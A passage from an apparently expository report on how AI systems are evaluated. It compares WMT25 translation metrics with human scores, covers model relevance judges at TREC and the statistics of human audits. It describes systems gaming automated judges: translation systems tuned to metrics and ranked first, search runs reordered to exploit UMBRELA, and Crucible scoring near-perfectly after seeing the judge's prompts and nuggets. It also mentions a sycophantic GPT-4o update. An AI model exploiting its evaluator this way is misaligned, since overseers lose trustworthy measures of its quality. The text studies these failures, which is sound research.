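The failure was of a different kind in English–Egyptian Arabic, where annotators gave Shy 3.2 out of 100 and Wenyiil 1.4. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and quality estimation metrics usually have no information about which variety the user requested. Training on such a metric therefore does not reward a system for using the right dialect. The three annotators agreed unusually well, with a correlation of 0.96, so there is little doubt about the result.

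Cohere, which developed Command A, also entered a version tuned for the competition with preference optimization and MBR decoding. People scored both versions in seven language pairs for which AutoRank used learned metrics. Lower is better for AutoRank, and higher is better for the human score.

| Language pair | AutoRank, original → tuned | Human score, original → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
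| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | 6.0 → 2.9 | −4.7 → −4.3 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

AutoRank showed a large improvement in every language pair. Human raters found a clear improvement in the first three pairs, no significant change in Italian or Korean, a slight loss in German and a severe loss in Arabic. No one could have distinguished these cases using the AutoRank column alone. Command A was also one of the five automatic judges, which may have raised the AutoRank results of the version built from it.

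In Arabic, four of the five metrics scored the tuned version higher. Only the GPT-4.1 judge scored it lower, with a drop from 80.0 to 75.4. The judge and the annotators had the same five systems at the top in Arabic, but averaging the judge's scores with the other metrics hid this agreement. The judge was still far off on the gaps between systems. It gave Shy 75.0 and DeepSeek-V3 75.7, while the annotators gave them 3.2 and 56.8.

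*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) reports that large language models performed strongly when comparing whole systems, but older reference-based metrics were better at scoring individual passages, which a reward has to do.

### Where they agreed

In Czech–Ukrainian, both rankings had the same ten machine systems in the top ten and the same three in the top three, though the order of those three differed. In English–Korean, both rankings put Shy, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 first, second and third among the machine systems, although people could not reliably separate Shy from Gemini.

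English–Icelandic is the most informative language pair. AutoRank put Shy first, but human evaluators put it fourth among the machine systems, 14 points behind Gemini. Without Shy, the top eight systems are the same in both rankings and in the same order, except that Erlendur and GPT-4.1, whose human scores differed by 0.3, are swapped. The metrics ordered most of the leading systems well, and their largest error was ranking Shy first, a system that had been optimized for related metrics.

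A team that looked only at the overall correlation between the two rankings could easily miss that mistake, even though people usually care about first place.

The organizers also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would evaluate. There were too many to check them all, so they took the eight best small open systems by AutoRank and filled the remaining places, up to about 18, with the next best of any kind. In Arabic, Command A was the last large or closed model to make the cut. With a slightly worse AutoRank, it would have been left out of the human evaluation, which ranked it second.

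### How far to trust the human ranking

The human scores also have problems. The correlation between annotators on the control task was only 0.23 for English–Chinese, 0.28 for English–Japanese and 0.17 for English–Maasai. Even professional English–Maasai translations scored below 10 out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues list a single annotator for each of English–Czech and Czech–German, so they could not report agreement for those pairs. The professional translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs, which may reflect weak translations, hard texts or the annotators' tastes.

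A machine translation researcher re-examined the English–Serbian annotations and found that annotators had marked some correct passages as errors and missed some obviously wrong words. Some annotators had marked every word wrong because a system used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and their scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90. The researcher then re-annotated 40 documents for nine of the entries. Claude 4 fell from 85.9 to 63.2 and an online translation service fell from 84.0 to 70.7, but Gemini, Shy, GPT-4.1 and the human translation stayed ahead of the others. These are one person's labels on 40 documents, so they can't settle the ranking.

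Such errors are a smaller danger to this comparison than the metrics' errors are, because no team trained against the 2025 annotators.

### What carries over to chatbots

Combining metrics did not remove the bias, and this is the result that transfers most directly. AutoRank's five metrics came from four developers and included two general-purpose language models, but their average still ranked Shy first almost everywhere. Model-graded rubrics had the same problem of shared errors, and here people confirmed it by scoring the trained systems' own output. WMT repeats the human check on new texts every year, which would also suit chatbots.

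The annotators' task is harder to transfer to chatbots. An annotator can compare a translation with its source text sentence by sentence. Chatbot tasks with a supplied document, such as summarization, come closest to this, but a request for medical advice has no source text to compare the answer with.

The source text also determines roughly how long a translation should be, so the padding that earned chatbots high rubric scores would be easy to spot. Translations are therefore easier for humans to check than the output of most chatbot tasks, and translation probably offers fewer ways to exploit a judge.

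Translators have also had years to agree on what counts as an error and how serious it is. Chatbot evaluators would first have to decide whether a missing warning is a major error, or whether 2,000 unnecessary characters are an error at all. Even for translation, a list of errors leaves out some of what makes a text good. Literary passages received the highest scores at WMT25, possibly because a flat translation can be free of errors. The researcher who rechecked Serbian also marked especially idiomatic passages, and GemTrans had the most, although it had finished in the middle of the ranking.

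*WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that texts would come with additional instructions on how to translate them, which moves translation somewhat closer to chatbot work. WMT (2026) again promises human evaluation, and the organizers titled their findings "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale," according to the references in *Hy-MT3* (2026). The companion findings on automatic evaluation are titled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators," so smaller judges are apparently improving too.

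*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a model judge that gave human-corrected machine translations an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, but gave translations that people wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3. The judge may be rewarding polish or penalizing translators who depart from the structure of the source. According to the paper, only human judgments can separate the two explanations.

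## Search evaluation with model-made relevance judgments

WMT's organizers use metrics for a preliminary ranking and human judgments for the official one. In search evaluation, some researchers have proposed using a model judge for the official ranking instead. Their judge closely reproduced the human ranking in a large public competition, which is about the best evidence so far for replacing human evaluation. The same competition also shows the effect of search systems using the judge themselves.

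### How people score a search system

The best-known public test of search systems is TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs every year. The organizers supply a collection of documents and a set of queries, called topics. Each team submits runs, which are ranked lists of passages for every topic. Assessors can't grade millions of passages, so the organizers pool the top results from many runs, and the assessors grade only those.

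A common relevance scale goes from 0 to 3. A passage gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the query, 1 if it is related but doesn't answer it, 2 if the answer is unclear or mixed in with other material, and 3 if the passage is all about the query and contains the exact answer.

The usual score is nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a run for putting the best passages first. A common version adds up

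g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + g₃/log₂(4) + …,

where gᵢ is the grade of the passage in position i, and divides the sum by what the best possible order would earn. If a run returns three passages with grades 3, 0 and 2, the sum is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The best order, 3, 2, 0, would earn 4.26, so the run scores 0.94.

Researchers reuse the labels for years to test new systems, so a labeling method has to work for systems that nobody has built yet as well as for the runs in the original competition.

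### UMBRELA and the case for replacing assessors

*UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) introduces an open-source tool that uses GPT-4o to judge relevance in place of human assessors. It copies a method from Microsoft's search engine Bing. The prompt contains the query, one passage, the four grades and instructions to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, then output a grade.

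The argument for such a tool rests on accuracy as well as cost. Assessors often grade results for queries they didn't write, and can misread what the searcher wanted. For one TREC query about the daily life of Thai people, an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about the Thai flag. UMBRELA gave it 0, which looks like the better label. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports that Bing has used model labels alongside expert human labelers since late 2022. Microsoft's researchers chose their prompt by comparing its labels with feedback from real searchers, and found that models could do much better than third-party human judges. The company still regularly checks the labels against those of trained assessors.

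Researchers usually compare two rankings of systems with Kendall's τ, which is 1 minus twice the share of pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. On five years of older TREC data, rankings based on UMBRELA's labels had a τ of 0.87 to 0.94 with rankings based on the assessors' labels. Agreement on individual passages was much lower, with a κ of 0.31 to 0.37 on the four-grade scale.

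Both figures can be right because wrong grades, like wrong verdicts on single facts, can largely cancel out when averaged. They stop canceling out when a system selects the passages that the judge overrates.

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested UMBRELA at the TREC 2024 competition on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system retrieves passages and has a language model write an answer from them, but this test covered only retrieval. It used 77 runs from 19 teams, and 27 topics that NIST's assessors had labeled entirely by hand. The topics were new, so GPT-4o could not have memorized the labels.

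The rankings from UMBRELA's labels and from the manual ones had a τ of 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the measure. The researchers also tried having UMBRELA filter the pool before people graded it, and having people correct UMBRELA's labels. Neither procedure brought the ranking closer to the fully manual one, so human help seemed to add cost without much benefit. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring how good a run is.

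The study's τ was only 0.55 on single topics. No second assessor labeled the same passages, so it is unclear how closely two human rankings would have agreed. The 0.89 could therefore be as good as any judge can do or noticeably worse.

### What happens when systems reorder with the judge

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) reproduced the high correlation but disputed the conclusion. An earlier paper, *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), found a τ of 0.86 with GPT-3.5 but still advised against dropping human assessors, partly because models would end up grading models.

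Clarke and Dietz point out that a tool for grading passages can also sort them. A team can run UMBRELA on its own results and submit the passages in order of grade, highest first. TREC allows any automatic reordering.

A Waterloo team submitted two runs to TREC 2024 that used a model judge to rank passages, and only one did well under human assessment. For the first, the team pooled the top passages from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade them and then compare the best ones in pairs. The team designed this run to exploit the automatic evaluation, UMBRELA, where it came 5th, but it came 28th under the human assessors. For the second, the team reordered the organizers' baseline run with a model judge. This was a real improvement, since the run rose from 9th to 4th under the assessors as well as from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA.

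To see what would happen if everyone did this, Clarke and Dietz reordered all the submitted runs using UMBRELA's official labels. The reordered runs consistently improved when scored with the human labels, so adding such a judge is worth considering when building a search system.

UMBRELA's scores overstated the quality of the reordered runs. Twelve of these runs scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA, which would leave almost no room for improvement, but the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 under the human labels. The table shows how well the two rankings matched before and after reordering.

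| Runs compared | τ, original runs | τ, reordered runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

The first row is the strongest evidence. UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed on about 8 percent of pairs before reordering and 18 percent after.

The lower rows are weaker evidence than they appear. Most of the disagreement among the top 20 existed before the runs were reordered, when τ was already only 0.51. The negative τ for the top five means that the rankings disagreed on 7 of 10 pairs, but a random order would disagree on at least that many about a quarter of the time. Reordering every run with the same labels also makes the runs more alike. With 27 topics, human scores between 0.68 and 0.72 may be too close to rank reliably, so some of the drop in τ probably comes from noise in the human ranking,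 not only from bias in UMBRELA's.

The gap between 0.95 and 0.70 has a separate cause. UMBRELA scored a ranking built from its own grades, as in the best-of-16 example.

The simulation is an extreme case because it used exactly the labels that later scored the runs. Real teams would have to produce their own labels, but the tool and its prompt are public. They wouldn't need GPT-4o, since *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) found that DeepSeek V3 performs about as well.

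### Rankings that no one tuned to the judge

A judge can also favor model-based search systems that have not copied its labels. Balog and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, took the top 100 passages that BM25, a classic keyword formula, had found for each topic in older TREC data. They reordered these passages in several ways and had Gemini 1.5 Pro grade them with UMBRELA's prompt. These are the nDCG scores on the 2019 topics:

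| Order of the passages | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a model trained for ranking | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing passages in pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Sorted by the assessors' own grades | 0.892 | 0.864 |

The last ranking is clearly the best under the human labels, but the judge scored it below both model-based rankings. Balog and colleagues call this a bias toward rankers based on language models. The bias did not come from favoring machine-written text, since having Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages made no significant difference to the judge's scores.

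The comparison is also circular, because the last order is based on the same human labels used to score it, so it necessarily gets the best score those passages allow. A second assessor would have disagreed with some of the grades and scored that order lower. The reversal shows that the ranking models and the judge agree with each other more than either agrees with the assessors. Attributing all of that disagreement to errors by the judge assumes that the assessors were right.

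### The co-adaptation argument

Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, a short workshop paper from 2026, turned the reordering result into a general argument about how a good judge stops being one. It has four steps:

1. Validation. Researchers compare a judge with human assessors on the systems that exist at the time, and the two agree.
2. Adoption. Developers build the judge into new systems to reorder results, filter training data or label it. People confirm that the systems improve.
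3. Loss of validity. The next leaderboard is full of systems that share the judge's signal. Their scores partly measure access to that signal, and the old validation did not include any systems like them.
4. Deployment. Researchers and companies trust the leaderboard and adopt worse systems.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Dietz compares it to defining the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, which would give BM25 a perfect score without making it a perfect search engine. The remedy is to compare the judge with fresh human judgments of current systems in every evaluation cycle. The judge's score is then valid only for the data, human labels and kind of systems in that comparison.

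The evidence for the first three steps is fairly good. TREC 2024 supplied the validation, and the reordering experiment showed both the real gains and the loss of agreement. However, that experiment imposed universal adoption, and nobody has yet shown a real leaderboard becoming less reliable over several years as more teams adopt a judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports the same reordering numbers, but it uses the same TREC data, so it is not independent evidence.

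The fourth step is the most speculative. Companies usually test a new search system on real users before adopting it, and Microsoft checks its labels against human ones. Academic researchers seem more at risk because many compare systems only on shared test collections.

The argument also applies to a system that doesn't contain the judge but is better than it. Dietz and colleagues quote Ian Soboroff of NIST, who warns that a model that writes the correct answers also sets a ceiling on measured performance. If a new system finds a relevant passage that the judge fails to recognize, its score falls. A judge can also become outdated even if developers do nothing to cause it. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for the loss of agreement between a fixed judge and human standards as users, policies or cases change.

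The two sides of this dispute overlap. Soboroff and Nick Craswell of Microsoft co-wrote the TREC 2024 study that recommended replacing assessors, and Craswell also co-wrote *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. Clarke co-wrote the version of the TREC study published in 2025. Both sides accept that UMBRELA ranked most of the 2024 runs well. They disagree about whether one good match with human rankings justifies using the judge on later systems, and the reordering experiment is a strong reason to think it does not.

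### Systems with access to the evaluation's secrets

Human-made material can also lose its value once developers have it. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long reports with citations. The evaluation uses nuggets, which are questions with known answers that a good report should cover. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, one nugget is the question of what the lawsuits allege.

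The test used 19 report requests from TREC 2024. Assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets for each request without help from a language model. An automatic judge, Auto-ARGUE, used Llama-3.3-70B to check each sentence of a report for nuggets and whether the cited document supported it.

The researchers designed a system, Crucible, around this kind of evaluation. It generates its own guesses at the nuggets, finds sentences in the retrieved documents that answer them, and assembles those sentences into a report. The researchers then gave it access to parts of the evaluation that are supposed to stay separate from the system.

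| Access given to Crucible | Effect on the automatic scores |
|---|---|
| The judge's citation prompt, used to discard unsupported sentences | Citation support up 18 to 20 percent |
| The judge's nugget prompt, used to discard sentences without a nugget | Nuggets per sentence up 11 to 140 percent, but usually fewer nuggets covered |
| The assessors' nuggets | Share of nuggets covered up 44 to 59 percent |
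| The nuggets and the prompts | 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures |

The last row is a worst case because Crucible received the exact nuggets, which a real system would have to guess. Crucible did guess some, including one about how much a court ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff. Guessing should be even easier when a language model drafts the nuggets and people only filter them, a common way to save effort.

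The test doesn't show how much of the increase was undeserved. The researchers compared only two reports by hand, both for the same request, and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts. One researcher found the citations in the filtered version more trustworthy.

In one TREC 2025 competition, filtering with the judge's prompt raised the team's automatic citation support score from 0.83 to 0.99, and its variants all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The competitions set different tasks, so the gap does not directly measure inflation. However, the automatic scores were too close to separate the variants, while people found large differences between the team's methods.

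### Can developers build human judgment into a system?

Dietz rejects most safeguards that are cheaper than human judgment because developers can put anything into a system that organizers can put into an evaluation, including a panel of judges or varied prompts. This is already happening to some extent. TREC's *ensemble_umbrela1* (2025), which the organizers entered in a relevance judgment subtask, took a majority vote over several UMBRELA variants. A year later, *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) listed "ensemble judging" as part of a competing system. Dietz argues that human judgment is different because developers cannot embed it as a reusable component "in the same way." *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of the argument, drops the qualification and says they cannot embed it at all.

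Once human judgments exist as data, developers can copy them or train on them. Developers have trained search systems on human relevance labels for decades, and COMET and many reward models also learn from human ratings. *Insider Knowledge* shows a system using human-written nuggets to get nearly perfect scores.

The qualified claim holds up better, because a team can copy a public judge more accurately than it can imitate a person. Running UMBRELA gives a team nearly the same labels as the organizers, including the errors, while training on human labels only approximates how the next assessor will grade a new topic. In the DeepMind experiment, RankT5, which learned from labeled examples, scored 0.731 under the human labels, while sorting by those labels scored 0.892. Fresh assessors can catch errors that come from the imitation rather than from the human labels.

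Fresh human raters cannot catch errors that they share with the people whose ratings trained the system, which is probably why OpenAI's A/B test missed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update. Fresh raters therefore help less the more their errors correlate with those of the earlier raters. That correlation is probably lower for TREC assessors checking a passage against a stated information need than for people clicking on answers they like, but nobody has measured it.

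The same goes for a secret model judge. Developers can train against judges in general, as Dietz says, but they cannot run one whose prompt and model they do not know. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, which Dietz co-wrote a year earlier, recommends such blind set-ups, along with rotating judges. A hidden judge still gives some protection, but less than fresh human labels if it shares most of its errors with the public judges, which seems likely given how similar the judges in the rubric studies were.

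How people take part matters too. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* also advises against showing people the judge's verdict first. It proposes that experts decide which facts, or nuggets, an answer needs and that a model then search the answers for them. This uses human time well, but Crucible's filters exploited the second step. People would also have to write new nuggets for each cycle and check a sample of the model's matches by hand.

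## How many human judgments are needed and what they cost

People can check every new system only if a modest number of labels is enough for each one. It often is, provided that people label outputs from the system being tested.

### The price of a label

Chen and colleagues give the sizes of five benchmarks, which total 1,347 prompts. At the 2023 price of $4 per answer, checking one model's answers to all of them would cost about $5,400.

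The true price would probably be higher. Min and colleagues paid 15 to 25 dollars an hour, so 4 dollars bought about 12 minutes of work, or roughly 20 seconds for each of the 35 facts in a ChatGPT biography. A checker can work that fast when all the facts concern one person and a single Wikipedia article covers most of them. With open-domain questions, every answer is about a new subject, and the evidence may be on several websites. Seo and colleagues' annotators spent about four minutes on each example, even though they only had to compare a statement with a supplied document.

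At four minutes per claim and $20 an hour, checking a claim costs $1.33, about 12 times as much as checking a fact in those biographies. Answers from Chen and colleagues' trained model contain about 40 claims each, so checking every claim in 1,347 of them would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $72,000.

Specialists cost even more. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues) gives clinical text as an example of a field where labels are especially expensive. If a specialist charges 100 dollars an hour and needs ten minutes per claim, judging each claim costs about 17 dollars.

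*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) assumes that each judgment of a whole answer costs 5 dollars from a person and a cent or less from a model. These are round numbers for a scenario, not surveyed prices, but the human figure is plausible. Feng and colleagues' students averaged 7.3 to 10.4 minutes per comparison, which would cost about 2.40 to 3.50 dollars at 20 dollars an hour.

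Repeating a human evaluation can require the original evaluators as well as money. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to assess models on executive decisions, warns that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Once the original experts are no longer available, adding a newer model therefore means running the whole study again.

### How many claims people have to check

Fortunately, nobody has to check every claim. If people check n independent, randomly chosen claims and find that a share p is supported, the 95 percent margin of error is

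1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Estimating a precision of 50 percent with a margin of 3 percentage points requires a sample of about 1,067 claims. At 1.33 dollars per claim, that costs about 1,400 dollars. The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of claims in the benchmark, so sampling is much cheaper than a full check. Halving the margin requires four times as many claims.

This margin applies to one model's precision. If people check the same number of claims from a second model, the margin on the difference in precision between the two models is about 1.4 times as wide, or 4.2 points.

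### Combining human labels with the judge's scores

A judge has usually scored thousands of claims already, and those scores can reduce the number of human labels. The standard method is prediction-powered inference. Let H be 1 if a person finds a claim supported and 0 otherwise, and let J be the judge's verdict on the same scale. The average of H equals the average of J plus the average of H − J. Researchers can therefore estimate the average of J from a large number N of judged claims, and the average of H − J from the n claims that people also checked:

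estimate = (mean of J over N claims) + (mean of H − J over n claims).

If the judge accepts 60 percent of 20,000 claims, and people accept 5 percentage points more than the judge in the audited sample, the estimate is 65 percent. As long as the audited claims are a random sample of the same population, the estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is. When the two sets of claims do not overlap, the variances add:

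variance = Var(J)/N + Var(H − J)/n.

With tens of thousands of judged claims, Var(J)/N is close to zero, so the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the audit. H − J is 0 when the person and the judge agree and 1 or −1 when they disagree. The variance of H − J is the share of disagreements minus the square of the judge's average bias.

Suppose precision is 50 percent and the judge disagrees with people on 16 percent of claims, half in each direction. The variance of H − J is then 0.16, and the variance of H alone is 0.25. A margin of error of 3 points therefore requires about 683 human labels instead of 1,067.

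The method can also backfire. A judge that disagrees on 30 percent of claims gives H − J a variance of 0.30, so adding its scores makes the estimate worse than human labels alone. The remedy is to give the judge's scores a weight λ:

estimate = (mean of H over n claims) + λ × (mean of J over N claims − mean of J over n claims).

If the judge accepts a higher share of the audited claims than of claims in general, the audited sample was probably easy, so the formula lowers the human average. The judge's weight, λ, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (full). For large N, the best weight is the covariance of H and J divided by the variance of J. Using it multiplies the number of human labels needed by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between H and J.

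The table gives the labels needed for a margin of 3 points when the judge has no net bias and N is very large.

| Model's precision (%) | Judge disagrees on (%) | People alone | Judge at full weight | Judge at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 1,067 | 683 | 574 |
| 50 | 30 | 1,067 | 1,281 | 896 |
| 90 | 16 | 384 | 683 | 379 |

In the last row, the judge is right about 84 percent of claims but saves only five labels. When 90 percent of claims are supported, its mistakes outnumber the unsupported claims it is supposed to find.

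Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested these methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They treated a random tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair, as the human sample and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They repeated the split 1,000 times and calculated 90 percent confidence intervals. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected judge's interval never contained the true win rate. With the best weight, the intervals contained the true win rate about 90 percent of the time.

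However, the corrected intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. By the usual formula, the same 41 to 49 votes without any judge would give intervals of 24 to 26 points. The correction removed the judges' bias, but using the judges does not seem to have made the estimate more precise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that a corrected judge improves on human labels alone only for some combinations of judge accuracy and model score.

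### Claims from the same answer

All these numbers assume independent claims, but claims from one answer tend to be right or wrong together. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, employer and date of death all wrong. If people check m claims per answer and the correlation between claims in the same answer is r, they need

1 + (m − 1) × r

times as many claims as the simple formula gives.

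Checking a single claim per answer avoids the problem, but the checker must then read up on a new subject for every claim. The table is based on three assumptions: r is 0.1, checking each claim takes four minutes, and preparing for each new answer takes another four minutes. The target is again a margin of 3 points at 50 percent precision, without a judge.

| Claims checked per answer | Answers | Claims | Hours |
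|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,067 | 1,067 | 142 |
| 3 | 427 | 1,280 | 114 |
| 40 (all) | 131 | 5,228 | 357 |

Under these assumptions, checking a few claims from each of many answers is the cheapest plan, and checking whole answers is by far the most expensive. A higher correlation would favor checking fewer claims per answer. The 4-dollar figure is for checking whole answers, so it overstates what an audit has to cost.

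The sampling method also has to match the metric. Averaging each answer's precision weights all answers equally, whereas pooling all the claims gives longer answers more weight. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) addresses a similar mismatch in search, where people label single documents but the metric is calculated for a whole query. It reformulates prediction-powered inference to handle this mismatch, which the standard method cannot do. The judge's mistakes also cluster within answers, so the margin of error has to be calculated with answers rather than claims as the unit, even when the judge has scored thousands of claims.

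### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no better than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. Their proof covers right-or-wrong scores and random samples, and assumes that the judge's scores are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are.

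They first show that no unbiased method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best weight, so the number of labels cannot fall below 1 − ρ² times the original number. They then show that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge gives 10 wrong verdicts. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers along with 10 correct ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones is then 0.44, which means people still have to label 56 percent as many answers as they would without the judge. The saving is smaller if some of the judge's mistakes are wrong answers it accepted.

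In experiments with multiple-choice questions and with GPT-4 as a judge of chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible saving was usually well under half. With right-or-wrong verdicts, it exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge express its confidence as a probability increased the saving a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the saving slightly exceeded half for a model that was 5 percent less accurate.

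The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, its judgments can make each human label worth up to four labels instead of two. A judge with good search results could plausibly be that accurate, since checking a claim against evidence is easier than recalling it. The theorem also applies to inexpensive human raters. If crowd workers are less accurate than the model, their labels can replace at most half of the expert labels.

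### What agreement statistics establish

A judge's rate of agreement with people puts only a loose limit on its bias. A judge that agrees with people on 84 percent of claims could score a model 16 points too high, if all its errors are wrong acceptances, or 16 points too low, if all are wrong rejections. It can also overrate one model and underrate another, as Dorner and colleagues point out. Without further evidence, 84 percent agreement on both models guarantees that the judge ranks them correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 32 points.

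In their most striking example, the judge ranks several models in exactly the reverse order of accuracy. The models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets everything right that the judge gets right, plus some questions that the judge gets wrong. Each additional correct answer contradicts the judge and so lowers the model's score.

Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance, is more useful than raw agreement. When people and the judge accept the same share of claims, κ equals the correlation ρ, which determines how many human labels the judge saves. In that case, VeriScore's κ of 0.65 with the annotators' consensus would mean about 42 percent fewer labels are needed.

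*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with κ for 21 judges from nine companies. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with expert labels, the judges agreed with people 79 to 85 percent of the time, but κ was 0.38 to 0.51. Some of this gap probably comes from ties rather than chance. With two equally common labels, 85 percent agreement would give a κ of 0.70, and the agreement figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie. Even so, the κ values suggest much less room to reduce human labeling than the agreement rates do.

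A judge's agreement on one task also does little to predict its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest κ of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but came 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognize objectively correct answers.

A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence, because a judge that always chose the answer shown first would be perfectly consistent. When Norman and colleagues repeated their test, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave nearly the same verdicts as before, with a reliability of at least 0.95, yet both had a strong position bias. Saha and colleagues' method spends more repeat queries on answers with unstable scores, which roughly halves the queries needed for a given accuracy. It assumes that a judge's errors on each answer average out to zero, so it reduces noise but not bias.

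The alternative annotator test is a stricter check of whether the judge could take a human annotator's place. Researchers leave out one annotator at a time and check whether the judge matches the remaining people at least as well as the omitted person did. The test needs at least three annotators to be informative, and the factuality audit by Amatya and colleagues had two. Their figures would give a split result, because VeriScore agreed with one annotator slightly more than the two annotators agreed with each other, and with the second annotator slightly less.

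Passing such a test is a good reason to use a judge on similar answers, but not on answers from a model trained to maximize that judge's scores.

### Why the labels must come from the trained model

The gain that a judge reports after training is

judged gain = true gain + (judge's bias after training − judge's bias before training).

An audit of the base model measures the judge's bias only before training. If researchers add a correction based on this audit to the scores of both the base and trained models, it cancels out and the gain stays the same. The confidence interval doesn't account for any change in the judge's bias during training, even if it looks reasonable.

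Chen and colleagues' gain of 23.1 points, from 45.0 to 68.1 percent, can illustrate how much this matters. In the hand audit, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted and 65 percent of those it rejected, so 35 percent of the rejected claims were actually supported. Applying these rates to both models gives

- before training: 0.97 × 45.0 + 0.35 × 55.0 = 62.9 percent
- after training: 0.97 × 68.1 + 0.35 × 31.9 = 77.2 percent.

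Both precision figures rise, but the gain shrinks to 14.3 points. Many claims VeriScore rejected before training were true, so each claim that moves from rejected to accepted adds only 0.62 supported claims on average.

The calculation assumes that training did not make VeriScore's acceptances less reliable. The table shows the gain if people would confirm fewer of the accepted claims after training, with everything else unchanged.

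| Accepted claims that people confirm after training (%) | Gain in precision (points) |
|---|---|
| 97 | 14.3 |
| 90 | 9.6 |
| 80 | 2.7 |
| 76 | 0 |

These figures are illustrations rather than estimates of the real gain, because the rates come from other, lightly trained models and from a sample that was not representative of ordinary claims. Uncertainty in the 65 percent figure alone could move the 14.3 points to anywhere between about 12 and 17.

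Another way of using the same rates gives the opposite result. At 45.0 percent precision, they imply that VeriScore accepts 69 percent of supported claims and rejects 96 percent of unsupported ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, assumes that these two percentages stay fixed:

true precision = (share accepted + 0.96 − 1) / (0.69 + 0.96 − 1).

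Unrounded figures give a precision of 98 percent after training and a gain of 35 points. A small model answering from memory is very unlikely to be that accurate, so VeriScore's error rates probably did not stay fixed in this sense. But no one has tested the assumption behind the 14.3 points either, so borrowed error rates cannot show even whether the reported gain is too large or too small.

A judge's error rates vary with the models being judged. In the Chatbot Arena test by Chen, Lu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recognized an estimated 82 percent of Claude's wins and 64 percent of its losses against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 64 and 50 percent against Qwen3. Each estimate comes from fewer than 50 votes, so some of the difference is chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that uneven judge performance can make an evaluation biased or unstable, and allows for separate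 error rates in different groups of outputs. Chen, Lu and colleagues leave open what happens when the audited answers differ in style from the rest, as training can cause them to do.

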